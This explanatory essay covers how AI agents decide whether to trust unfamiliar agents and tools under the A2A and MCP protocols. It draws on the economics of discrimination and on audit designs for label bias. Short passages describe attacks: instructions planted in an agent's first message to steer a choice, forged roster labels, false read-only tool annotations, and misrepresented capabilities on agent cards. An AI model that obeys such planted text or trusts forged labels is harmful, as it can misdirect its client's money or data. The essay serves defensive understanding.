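# How AI agents decide whether to trust unfamiliar agents: labels, track records and reputation

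## What does an AI agent know about another agent it has never dealt with?

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and often memory that carries out tasks by itself. The model plans a step, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the process. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish an agent from a simple prompt to a model in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. The software around the model, called the harness, shows it information, runs its tools and passes messages to other agents. Agents now hand some of their work to other agents or outside services, including some they have never dealt with. Researchers have begun to study how agents choose among unfamiliar ones, using ideas from the economics of discrimination and research on online reputation.

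Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier abroad, and three payment agents that it has never used offer to make the transfer. If it picks badly, the money may go to the wrong account and the company may never get it back. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) consider a similar case, in which an unfamiliar agent offers to execute a series of financial transactions, and ask what information could be a basis for trusting it. Their candidates are a record of past transactions, endorsements from other users or agents, verification of the underlying model, and certification by a recognised authority. The protocols through which agents meet today provide none of these by default, only text, most of it written by the unfamiliar agents themselves.

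### What the agent sees before the work starts

The agent card is the most likely starting point. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating work between agents that Google released in April 2025, a provider publishes this card as a small machine-readable file at a fixed address on its own web domain. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as "a self-describing manifest for an agent". It holds a name, a description, the provider, a version number, the ways to connect and a list of skills, each of which is little more than a label with some tags and example requests. A routing agent reads the skills to decide whether to send any work, which is why Ghumare (2026) calls the examples "closer to product copy than to documentation" in *A2A v1.0*, a developers' guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol. The other agent's internals, including its model,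 tools and memory, stay hidden. The company's agent can therefore learn from the cards that all three candidates offer foreign transfers, but not how many of their transfers went wrong.

The provider writes the card, and usually nobody else vouches for what is in it. A provider may sign its card cryptographically, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that signing is optional. Even a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. The client still has to decide whether the organisation behind the key deserves the work, as Ghumare stresses in the guide's second part. The owner of a domain can list any skill on its card, and *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study of published cards, treats misrepresented capabilities as one of its three categories of attack. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*,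 calls the card a signal that is "impossible to fake" because only the provider's own server can publish it, but that is true only of where the card comes from.

The agent may also encounter a payment service as a tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by Anthropic, governs how a model uses tools on outside servers. The harness requests a server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema, which sets out the fields the tool accepts. The model then picks from that list. A tool need not be an agent, though an agent can sit behind one. Either way, the model chooses without seeing the implementation. It can learn very little from a tool's name alone. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) counted 169 entries called send_email among 367,174 MCP tools, with 78 different sets of parameters between them. Server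 names are no better as identifiers, since two servers can have the same name.

All of this text comes from whoever runs the server. A server can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a flag that marks it as read-only. Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on annotations, a server can claim that a tool is read-only and delete your files anyway. The flag therefore helps only a client that already trusts the server, and can't help a client decide whether to trust an unfamiliar one. According to the same post, most clients treat installation as the signal of trust. So the person who installed the server has often made the decision already, perhaps months earlier, and the agent relies on that decision.

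Some agents and tool servers are listed in registries, which are catalogues that others can search. A2A has no standard registry. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* page describes curated catalogues but leaves the manner of registration outside the protocol. MCP has an official registry, still in preview, in which a server's developer writes the entry. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the developer must prove control of the GitHub account or web domain that appears in the server's name. If an entry appears under a bank's domain, the company's agent can therefore infer that someone with control of that domain published it. The registry leaves security scanning of the code to the sites that host the software and to downstream marketplaces. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", and the maintainers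 do not remove servers merely because they are buggy or have security holes. A listing therefore helps identify a server's publisher but does not certify the server. Better methods may come from a draft specification for how agents find and verify tools online, which Google, Microsoft, GitHub and others published in June 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*.

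Agents can also be strangers to one another inside a single program. An orchestrator is an agent that hands out work to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. Before the orchestrator assigns a task such as editing a file, the harness may show it a roster that labels each subagent with its model's name, its tier (a developer's strongest model or a cheaper one), or its model family, meaning the line of models from one developer, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. Whoever configures the harness controls these labels. In the test environment that Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built for *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the label and the connection to the running model are separate entries, so one can change without the other. The orchestrator cannot tell from the label whether the two match, and an attacker who can edit the roster can forge the label.

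Each payment agent answers an enquiry with a first message that its model writes on the spot and nobody edits. Some of the content may be useful, such as a fee or a sensible question about the supplier's bank. The tone may be terse or chatty, confident or full of caveats, and the phrasing may suggest which family of models wrote the message. The message may also contain instructions planted to steer the choice, which language models cannot reliably tell from their user's instructions.

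When anyone checks these materials at all, they mostly check who published them. The ordinary web has the same gap. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) observes that the certificates behind secure web addresses authenticate a domain, not its owner's conduct. The two protocols, like the web, were built for communication.

### Open and closed ecosystems

How much this matters depends on who chose the candidates. In a closed pool, one operator selects every agent, sets its permissions and writes its label. In an open ecosystem, anyone may publish an agent, and agents meet without a common operator who has vetted them both. Reid and colleagues add a middle tier, in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as on a marketplace. In their account, trust under a single operator rests on provenance, meaning where an agent comes from. Under shared rules, an intermediary supplies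 trust. In an open ecosystem, the parties either verify or go without trust.

Most deployments in 2026 are near the closed end. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and described deliberate coordination among several agents as rare. The main exception was coding, where commercial products start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Companies tend to limit customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering queries from a handbook. Consumers are less cautious, and their general-purpose agents, such as OpenClaw, have begun to appear as "users" of company services without approval from any risk department.

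Counts of agent cards also suggest that the open market is small. *We Have All the Cards* probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 public cards, about one per 116,000 domains. Lane looked where cards should be most common, among companies that already offer programming interfaces to outsiders, and in July 2026 found 65 providers with a card across 20,185 reachable hosts. Only ten of the cards met every structural requirement of the current standard, and 41 failed a hard requirement, which might prevent a client from reading them properly. A later listing from the same catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, has 421 providers and 258 conformant cards. The rise is steep, but a catalogue that keeps adding companies would show some growth even if the same share of companies had cards. Registration can also outpace use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites evidence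 that early blockchain registries of agents had many entries but little activity.

Hundreds of thousands of tools are in circulation, so models fairly commonly have to choose among unfamiliar ones from their descriptions. Agents that hire unknown agents for consequential work are still uncommon by comparison, so evidence about tool choice has to substitute for some of what nobody can yet observe directly. The problem also exists in a closed pool, where the operator may know its subagents well but the orchestrator has only a list of their labels.

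### Competence and good intent

Trust here means a decision to rely on another party at a risk of loss. Hu and colleagues use a broader definition from research on organisations, in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, based on expectations about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The narrower definition used here focuses on the act, such as whether the company's agent sent the money through this provider and how much it stood to lose. It does not require a view on whether a language model can feel confidence in anyone. Trust can also be partial, as when an agent sends a tenth of the sum first, or lets a subagent propose an edit but not save it.

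Deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar agent involves two expectations that are easily confused. Competence is whether the agent can do the job, such as converting currency, getting the account number right or noticing a duplicate invoice. Good intent is whether it will use that ability for the client. This doesn't require the model to have anything like a motive, since an agent may work against its client because its provider wrote its instructions that way or because someone later tampered with them. An agent can be highly competent and have no good intent at all, as when a thief uses a skilled payment agent to steal.

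Evidence that an agent is competent is often poor evidence that its provider is honest, and vice versa. A trial transfer of one euro shows that an agent can move money, but very little about what will happen to forty thousand, because a dishonest provider has every reason to pass the small test. A familiar company name may indicate that the provider has a reputation to lose, but it doesn't show whether this particular agent is any good. The A2A protocol doesn't cover the legal relationship between the two organisations, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, so any claim to compensation for a loss has to come from a contract or from general law.

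### Group cues, individual evidence and guarantees

A card's claim that an agent is fast and accurate is weak evidence on its own, because a bad agent's provider can make the same claim. Besides such claims, the company's agent can use three kinds of information.

Group cues are facts that a candidate shares with many others, such as its provider, model family, provenance (a registry or country, for example) and writing style. They are a coarse proxy for the quality of any particular candidate. Individual evidence is the candidate's own track record or its performance on a test. Guarantees add backing to the candidate's promise. A credential is a third party's assurance that a stated fact about the agent is true, while collateral is money that the provider puts up and forfeits if the agent fails.

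These categories can overlap. A credential that certifies a company covers every agent the company runs, so it is partly a group cue. A track record describes an individual agent only if that agent is still the one that earned it, and a provider can replace the underlying model overnight without changing the agent's name. For this reason, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address and link the operator, the software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

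Group cues take by far the least effort of the three to use. The provider's name is already in the card and the family label is already in the roster, so an agent can read them without an extra call or a wait. One belief about a provider also applies to every agent the provider runs, including any that just went online. The model may have picked up that belief in training, from what people had written about the company.

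The alternatives all take effort or money. A track record needs past dealings, someone who recorded them, and a way to get the record to a newcomer. Tests take time and money. Twenty trial transfers with each of the three payment agents would mean sixty transfers before the supplier is paid, and they could still easily miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand transfers. Guarantees need an outside party to vouch for the agent, or a provider willing to lock up funds. For a large payment, the effort and expense may be small compared with the possible loss, but hardly anyone would go to that trouble for a two-euro purchase or a one-line edit. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identity and reputation, builds on that idea, with client feedback for minor tasks and deposits or cryptographic proof for those with more at stake.

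Group cues are often easy to produce as well as to read. Anyone can type a well-known model's name into a description or imitate a house style, although controlling a bank's web domain is hard. How useful a cue is to the agent reading it therefore depends on how similar the group's members are and how hard it is for an outsider to pass as one of them.

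## When is it sound to judge a stranger by its group?

Whether a group cue is good enough to act on depends on what the client stands to gain and lose. Suppose a completed transfer is worth B to the company, a failed one costs it L, and the payment agent succeeds with probability p. Delegating brings in pB − (1 − p)L on average, while refusing brings in nothing. Delegation therefore pays when

p > L / (B + L).

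The same belief about a provider can be strong enough for one job and too weak for another. With 10 euros to gain and 90 to lose, the threshold is 0.9, so the provider has to succeed more than nine times in ten. With 10 euros to gain and 10 to lose, it only has to succeed more than half the time.

The sociologist James Coleman arrived at this rule for trust between people. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, he compared trusting someone to placing a bet, which is worthwhile if the odds of winning, p/(1 − p), exceed the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. In one example, a London banker lent £200,000 over the telephone to a Norwegian shipowner whose ship was being held by an Amsterdam shipyard until it received cash. The banker knew exactly how much the bank could lose, but not whether the owner would repay. Coleman thought that the probability is often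 the least known of the three quantities. People can also misjudge the possible loss and gain. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing change what their recruits expect to gain and lose, until joining seems rational. An unfamiliar agent could similarly play down the cost of a misdirected payment in its first message.

### What a check is worth

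Suppose that agents from a known provider succeed with probability 0.95 and agents from an unknown provider with probability 0.80. At the stakes above, trusting the known provider gains the client 5 euros on average, and trusting the unknown one loses 10. Suppose the client can also pay c euros to check beforehand whether a candidate would succeed and, for simplicity, that the check is never wrong. The client then delegates only to candidates that pass, so it gains 10 euros with probability p, never loses 90, and pays c either way. On average, checking is worth 9.5 − c for the known provider and 8 − c for the unknown one.

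| Cost of the check | Known provider (p = 0.95) | Unknown provider (p = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Check (worth 7.5) | Check (worth 6) |
| 6 | Trust without checking (worth 5) | Check (worth 2) |
| 9 | Trust without checking (worth 5) | Refuse (worth 0) |

A check on the known provider is worth at most 4.5 to the client, because it prevents a 5% chance of losing 90. A check on the unknown provider is worth up to 8, the average gain the client would miss by refusing that provider without a check. For any candidate, the check is worth the smaller of (1 − p)L and pB. Its value peaks at 9, when p is at the threshold. Coleman likewise argued that people look for information to move their estimate away from the point where the decision could go either way.

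People seem to ration their attention in a similar way. In field experiments for *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues recorded how much of an application employers and landlords chose to read. Employers put less effort into the résumés of applicants with negatively stereotyped minority names, whereas landlords sought more information about such applicants. Bartoš and colleagues explain the difference by how selective each market is. Employers who reject most applicants read closely mainly to find the few worth accepting, so they spend less time on those they already doubt. Landlords who accept most applicants are mainly looking for reasons to refuse, so they examine the doubtful ones more closely.

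The table treats each provider separately. If the company needs only one payment agent and a check costs 6, it will hire the known provider without a check, because that yields 5 rather than 2. If a check costs 2, it will check the known provider first and turn to the unknown one only if that check fails. A gap of 15 percentage points between two group averages can therefore give the known provider nearly all of the business, even though four in five of the unknown provider's agents would have done the job.

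### Combining a test with a group average

So far p has been a given. In practice the client has to estimate a stranger's quality from its group and from whatever test it can afford, and real tests make mistakes. The economist Edmund Phelps worked out in 1972 how an employer should combine the two. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, give a clean version of the model. Each candidate has a true quality, which varies within its group around a mean m with variance v. Its test score equals its true quality plus a random error with mean zero and variance n. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate of quality is

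estimate = b × score + (1 − b) × m, where b = v / (v + n).

The weight b is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality rather than noise. If b is one half and a candidate scores ten points above its group's mean, the client should expect five of those points to come from real quality and five from luck. The weight ranges from 0 for a useless test, where the client has only the group mean to go on, to 1 for a perfect test, where the client can ignore the group mean.

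Two agents might both score 80, one from a provider whose agents average 75 and the other from a provider whose agents average 60. If v and n are both 100, b is one half and the estimates are 77.5 and 70, a gap of 7.5 points despite the identical scores. If the noise variance falls to 25, b rises to 0.8 and the estimates become 79 and 76. The client could get that improvement by averaging four independent tests of the original kind, which divides the noise variance by four. A track record is in effect a long series of such tests, so it should shrink the gap further.

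Treating the two agents differently in this way is statistical discrimination, meaning unequal treatment based on beliefs about a group's average or reliability. If the group means are correct, the estimates are correct on average. For example, the agents from the weaker provider that score 80 on the noisier test have an average true quality of 70.

An agent can estimate how trustworthy a group is on average from its own past dealings. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) proposed StereoTrust, a model in which an agent sorts its past partners into groups by their profiles, works out how well each group behaved, and combines the results for every group to which a stranger belongs. In one example, a computer in Tokyo needs another machine to store a backup. In its past dealings, machines in Hong Kong were online at the same hours as it was more often than machines in London,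 so it first picks a machine in Hong Kong, even with no history of that particular machine. In a test on product reviews from the website Epinions, the categories in which a reviewer usually wrote were a reasonable guide to the quality of a new review, and the predictions improved when the model could also use some records of past behaviour. A client built on a language model may have no such history of its own.

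### When one group is harder to judge

Two groups with the same average quality can still fare differently. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) shifted the emphasis from a group's average quality to how well a test measures its members. Its evidence included the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white students. Among agents, a client might run the same trial on every provider and still understand the results better for a familiar one, for instance because it knows how that provider formats dates and account numbers.

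Suppose the true quality of two providers' agents averages 70 with a variance of 100, but the test's noise variance is 25 for the familiar provider and 100 for the unfamiliar one. The client should then give an agent's score a weight of 0.8 if it is from the familiar provider and 0.5 if it is from the unfamiliar one, with the remaining weight on the group average. An agent that scores 90 gets an estimate of 86 if it is from the familiar provider and 80 if it is from the unfamiliar one. For an agent that scores 50, the estimates are 54 and 60. The noisier test pulls the unfamiliar group's estimates closer to the mean, which hurts its high scorers and helps its low scorers. Averaged over all agents, the two groups get the same estimate.

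That balance disappears if the client hires only from the top. If it requires an estimate of at least 80, an agent from the familiar provider needs a score of 82.5 and an agent from the unfamiliar provider needs 90. About 13% of the first group and 8% of the second qualify, even though true quality is distributed identically in both. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case where the test is perfect for one group and uninformative for the other, and employers hire only workers they expect to be above average. Half of the first group is hired and none of the second. Fang and Moro report a related result by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch: as the number of candidates per position grows, the probability that the better-understood group fills every position approaches one. A client that picks one payment agent from a long list is close to this case.

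Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike uncertainty and therefore subtract a penalty for it from each estimate. In the example, the variance that remains after the test is 20 for the familiar provider's agents and 50 for the unfamiliar provider's, so the penalty would be two and a half times as large for the unfamiliar agents. Those agents would then be worse off on average as well. But Aigner and Cain doubted that such penalties explain much of the pay gap between workers, because a large firm can absorb the occasional bad hire, less cautious firms can profit from hiring undervalued workers, and a big penalty gives someone a reason to develop a better test. The first reason is weaker for a client that sends a single large payment, because it has no other payments to spread the loss across.

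### Distaste and error

Statistical discrimination differs from taste-based discrimination, which the economist Gary Becker analysed in the 1950s. Becker recalled in his *Nobel Lecture* that he used "discrimination coefficients" to study prejudice and hostility towards particular groups. Such a coefficient works like an extra cost that an employer attaches to dealing with someone, whatever that person's productivity. Suppose a client can choose between a favoured provider with p = 0.95, worth 5 on average, and a disfavoured provider with p = 0.98, worth 8. If the client attaches an extra cost of 4 to dealing with the disfavoured provider, it chooses the favoured one and gives up 3 in real money. Better information about success rates would not change its choice.

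According to the publisher's description of *The Economics of Discrimination*, Becker showed that market discrimination by a group lowers that group's own real income as well as the minority's. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* explains that employers without the prejudice could raise their profits by hiring the black workers whom others avoided. A language model could act as if it had such a prejudice without feeling anything, because training might make it more likely to choose one developer's name regardless of what it has read about quality.

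Unequal treatment can also come from a wrong belief. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily observers can mistake this for taste-based discrimination. In the experiment, some participants answered a set of questions as "workers". Others acted as "employers" and looked at 20 workers' profiles, which gave details such as country, gender, age and favourite films but nothing about performance. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker, knowing they would earn more if the worker had answered more questions correctly. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

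An economist who assumed that the employers had correct beliefs would conclude that they disliked Americans. But when asked, the employers told the researchers that they had expected much worse results from Americans, and this mistake explained most of the gap in offers. When the researchers told them the true averages and asked for offers to ten more workers, the employers changed their offers in the direction the averages implied. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination in ten economics journals and found that 49 tried to distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination, while only seven tested for inaccurate beliefs. Distinguishing these three causes in AI agents depends on how the experimenter designs the audit.

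Aigner and Cain thought such mistakes were unlikely to last in a competitive market, because an employer who overrates one group keeps overpaying for it and falls behind rivals who judge better. They found lasting error even less plausible than lasting prejudice, since a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money. They allowed for an exception, in which all current and potential employers make the same error. That exception could matter a great deal for AI agents, because many clients may run on the same few models and so share the same errors.

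Another reason for doubt, from Bohren and colleagues, is that some decisions produce little or no feedback. Suppose the unknown provider's true success rate is 0.95, but the client believes it is 0.80. If a check costs 2, the client checks the provider's agents, sees most of them pass and has reason to revise its belief. If a check costs 9, it refuses them all and learns nothing. Coleman describes a similar case among musical instrument makers around Nuremberg. After painful experiences with apprentices, nearly all of them had stopped trusting young people as a class to accept the long training. These makers took on no apprentices, so they had no way to notice if the next generation was more patient.

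More information corrects both overestimates and underestimates, so it doesn't always help the group that clients know less about. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, give a simple case in which every worker is either productive or not. Suppose half of a provider's agents are good, but clients believe that 70% are. Without a test, clients value every agent at 0.7. With a perfect test, they value the good ones at 1 and the bad ones at 0, for an average of 0.5. Better testing therefore hurts overrated providers and helps underrated ones. Escudé and colleagues find that extra information can widen the gap between two equally skilled groups, and is guaranteed to narrow it only under stringent conditions.

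### Old averages, mixed groups and forged labels

A client's belief can also be correct at first but out of date by the time the client uses it. If the known provider switches to a cheaper model and its success rate drops from 0.95 to 0.85, each unchecked transfer goes from gaining the client 5 on average to losing it 5, and the agent card may not show any change. A language model's information about providers is especially likely to be out of date because it may come from training data. The client can partly protect itself by giving recent outcomes more weight and by checking again after a new release, if the provider announces one.

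Even an up-to-date average is a poor guide to individuals in a group whose members differ widely, and it is a mistake to rely on it as though they were alike. Phelps's formula already allows for this through v, the variance of quality within each group. If v were 900 instead of 100, the weight on the noisier test would rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and the two agents that scored 80 would get estimates of 79.5 and 78.

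Without a test, a client can't see the variation within a group. Suppose the known provider runs ten payment agents, nine with a success rate of 0.99 and one with 0.59, for an average of 0.95. A client that gets one of the ten at random faces the odds it expected. But if the weak agent handles transfers abroad, a company that pays foreign suppliers will get it every time and lose 31 per transfer on average. The company can avoid this by using a narrower group, such as this provider's agents for foreign payments, but it will then have fewer past cases from which to estimate the average. Liu and colleagues refined StereoTrust along these lines by dividing each group into honest and dishonest members and estimating which of the two a stranger resembled.

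Forgery changes who is in the group. Suppose that 10% of the agents that carry the known provider's label are impostors with a success rate of 0.3. The success rate behind the label is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885.

This is below the threshold of 0.9, and a client that still trusts the label without checking now loses 1.5 per job on average. Such a client breaks even at a forgery rate of just under 8%. At about 23%, the well-known name is no more predictive than the unknown one. Forgery also hurts honest agents, because at 10% a client that understands the situation will check every agent with the label if a check costs 6, and refuse them all if it costs 9.

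Liu and colleagues assumed that a stranger's profile is generally hard to forge because a third party maintains it, as eBay does with a seller's transaction history. They expected their method to discard features that anyone could fake, because those features would no longer separate good partners from bad ones. This seems right in the long run, but the client has to suffer losses before it learns which features to discard, and at these stakes one failure cancels the gains from nine successes. Strangers also forge a label more often as more clients rely on it. A bank's web domain should resist forgery better than a model name.

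### Accuracy and fairness

If the averages are current and correct and every label is genuine, the estimates are as accurate as the available information allows, but acting on them may still be unfair. In Phelps's example with the noisier test, an agent from the weaker provider whose true quality is 80 gets an estimate of 70 on average, while an equally good agent from the stronger provider gets 77.5. The weaker provider loses business because of agents that were worse than this one.

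Aigner and Cain did not regard this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay is in proportion to its average productivity. They argued that equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against the more productive group. But they called the resulting inequality "profoundly disturbing" where earlier discrimination, for instance in schooling, had lowered a group's average. They also did not think that paying people what an employer expects them to produce is necessarily good social policy.

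The best argument for using accurate group averages is that ignoring them makes estimates less accurate. Suppose the client in Phelps's example hides the provider's name from itself and the two groups are equally large. It will then estimate both agents that scored 80 at about 75, which is too low for one and too high for the other. Its average squared error over all candidates rises from 50 to about 61. Those errors harm somebody, perhaps the supplier waiting for a payment that went astray. With the better test, the error rises only from 20 to about 22, so the case for using the label is much stronger where tests are poor or expensive.

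Aigner and Cain also questioned whether there is a clear line between judging individuals and judging groups. An employer can interpret a candidate's test score only by looking at what happened with other people who had that score, even though the score may look like the candidate's own characteristic. This suggests that a client can't avoid group judgements altogether. But groups still differ, because a provider can raise its agent's score by improving the agent, while it can't change the record of other firms in its country.

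That difference affects incentives. Fang and Moro describe a model by Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job. Workers whose test is noisier invest less, because employers notice less of any improvement. In the earlier example with equal averages, if a provider makes its agents ten points better, clients' estimates of them should rise by eight points if the provider is familiar and by only five if it isn't. The unfamiliar provider's agents may then fall behind, so an accurate judgement can contribute to the difference that later seems to justify it. Şensoy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) found a related effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. One player's stereotypical bias could hinder cooperation by giving the others a reason to defect.

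Some economists object to the concept of statistical discrimination. According to Quartz's *What is statistical discrimination*, William Spriggs saw it as an example of how racism enters modern economic theory, because it presents bigoted beliefs as the result of observed differences between groups. Bohren and colleagues found that most empirical work had assumed such beliefs were accurate, which gives his objection some force. This is a reason to demand proof that group averages are accurate before defending their use, whether by people or by AI agents.

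When an AI agent is judged by its group, the people who may be treated unfairly are mainly those who build, sell or depend on it. Few would think it unfair to avoid version 2 of a program because version 2 often fails. Avoiding every agent from a certain country is more troubling, because the label also covers people who had no part in the failures and the practice resembles the treatment that discrimination law was written to prevent.

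A client can also use a group average to decide whom to check instead of whom to refuse. In the delegation example with a check that costs 9, a client with no other candidate would lose only 1 on average by checking the unknown provider's agent, which would pass four times in five. If the known provider is also available, giving the unknown provider's agent the first chance costs 5 on average. A single client has little reason to do this, even if later clients would benefit from what it learned.

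## How can an audit tell whether a label, and not quality, drives the choice?

Suppose the company's log shows that its agent sent 90% of its transfers through the known provider. The agent may have favoured the name, but the known provider may also have charged lower fees, or its card may have appeared first in the list. An auditor can't separate these explanations using the log alone, because the label and everything else changed together. Economists who used wage surveys to study discrimination had the same problem, because employers see many things about applicants that surveys don't record. They solved it by running experiments that changed only the label.

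### Matched applications under different names

In a correspondence study, researchers send fictitious written applications to real employers and count the replies. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They answered most with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé of each kind got a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively African-American one, such as Lakisha Washington. They assigned the names at random, so neither set of names had better résumés on average.

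Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 applicants with white names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. No applicant got a call for 83% of the advertisements, so most employers showed no preference that the audit could measure. Employers called back more applicants with white names for 8.4% of the advertisements and more with African-American names for 3.5%.

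Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews. Two actors are never quite alike, and these actors knew what the study was for, which may have affected how they behaved. Paper applications avoid both problems, but a name may suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name and found little relationship. They also asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race.

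What such a study measures is the label effect, the difference in the probability of being chosen when the content x stays fixed:

label effect = P(chosen | label A, x) − P(chosen | label B, x).

The difference here was 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, they must have caused it, but we can't tell from the number why employers responded to them.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

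James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that even a perfectly matched study can give misleading results when two groups have the same average quality but one varies more than the other in ways the application doesn't show. Neumark explains their argument and offers a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

Suppose a client wants a payment agent with a quality above 80, and hires a candidate with a probability equal to the chance that the candidate meets this standard. The auditor writes identical cards for two providers. The agents' quality varies around the level the card suggests, with a standard deviation of 10 for one provider and 5 for the other.

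| Quality suggested by the card | Varied provider (SD 10) | Uniform provider (SD 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16% | 2% |
| 90 | 84% | 98% |

The client expects the same average from both providers and holds them to the same standard, but the unequal spread makes it appear biased. With weak cards, it appears biased against the uniform provider, because only an unusually good agent would meet the standard and the varied provider has more of those. With strong cards, it appears biased against the varied provider. Unequal spread can also hide a bias. If the client deducted 10 points from the varied provider for no good reason, the weak cards would get 2% under either label and the auditor would not detect the bias.

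Neumark's correction needs applications of different quality. In his model, the probability of being hired is

Φ((quality shown + penalty − standard) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the group's unseen spread and the penalty is negative for a group the employer dislikes. Five extra points on the card raise the bracket by 0.5 for the varied provider and by 1 for the uniform one. An auditor can estimate both of these responses, infer that one spread is twice the other, and then solve for the penalty. The method assumes that unseen quality follows a normal distribution and that an extra point on the card means the same for both groups. If the cards vary in several respects, the auditor can partly test the second assumption, because each should imply the same ratio.

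The correction could matter for the Boston and Chicago results. Stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. If the weaker response is real, Neumark's assumptions would suggest that qualities the résumé doesn't show vary more among African-American applicants. Wider variation helps applicants when callbacks are this rare, so the raw gap would understate the penalty for an African-American name.

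### Judging a client by its results

An audit can also look for bias by checking how the chosen candidates turned out, an approach that goes back to Becker. If a client demands more of one provider's agents, the few it accepts from that provider should do better than those it accepts from others. This outcome test needs only a log of hires and failures, not fictitious cards.

The outcome test can fail when providers have different mixes of good and bad agents. Suppose the client hires any agent with a success rate above 0.9. Half of provider A's agents have a success rate of 0.99 and half have 0.91, so the client hires them all and sees an average of 0.95. Half of provider B's agents have a success rate of 0.92 and half have 0.80, so the client hires only the better half and sees an average of 0.92. By the outcome test, the client would appear too lenient with B, although it applied the same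 threshold to both.

Comparing average success rates can also hide a real bias. Suppose B's agents succeed at 0.95 or 0.91, and the client requires at least 0.93 from B alone. Its hires from B then average 0.95, the same as its hires from A, but it has rejected agents from B that it would have accepted from A. An auditor should instead compare the agents that the client only just accepted from each provider, but can seldom identify them from a log. An experimenter can find the client's threshold by raising the success rate on an agent's card until the client accepts the agent.

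### Changing an agent's label

An AI agent is easier to audit than an employer because the auditor can present the same choice hundreds of times, start each time with an empty memory, and change a single word. In the basic relabelling test, the auditor changes only the provider's name and keeps the candidate's card, fee and first message the same. The auditor can also test how the client rates finished work, by putting an expensive model's name on a cheap model's answer, and the reverse, to see whether the rating depends on the answer or the name.

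Choosing what to compare a label with is harder. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) used several comparisons to study whether models go along with a wrong majority. In one version, seven peers had no group label. In another, the model and its peers belonged to the meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green". Swapping the colours gave almost the same results, so the colour itself was not responsible. Soffer and colleagues point out that even the unlabelled version may not have been neutral, because a model might assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human.

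In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), models judged how reliable a person's report was. They dismissed reports more often when the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail (that the person was tall, left-handed or late) than when it gave no description. An auditor who compared "a French participant" only with "a participant" would therefore confuse the effect of nationality with the effect of adding any description. It is better to compare "a French participant" with a participant given another description of similar length.

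An audit also needs to control for position in the list, since models often favour an option because of where it appears. Rotating the order so that every label appears equally often in each position prevents a position effect from being mistaken for a preference for a label. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, randomised the order and also ran a version in which both candidates were algorithms, named A and B or given random strings. The models were equally good at finding the better candidate under either name, which makes it more likely that the words "human" and "algorithm" caused the differences in the main experiment.

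### How much is a label worth?

With more than two candidates, or with several features changing at once, a simple difference in percentages is no longer enough. The usual tool is the conditional logit, a model of choice from a list. It gives each candidate i a score,

V = β × quality + λ × label + π × position,

and the probability of choosing candidate i is exp(V of i) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all candidates. The label variable is 1 for the familiar provider and 0 otherwise, and the position variable is 1 for the first place in the list.

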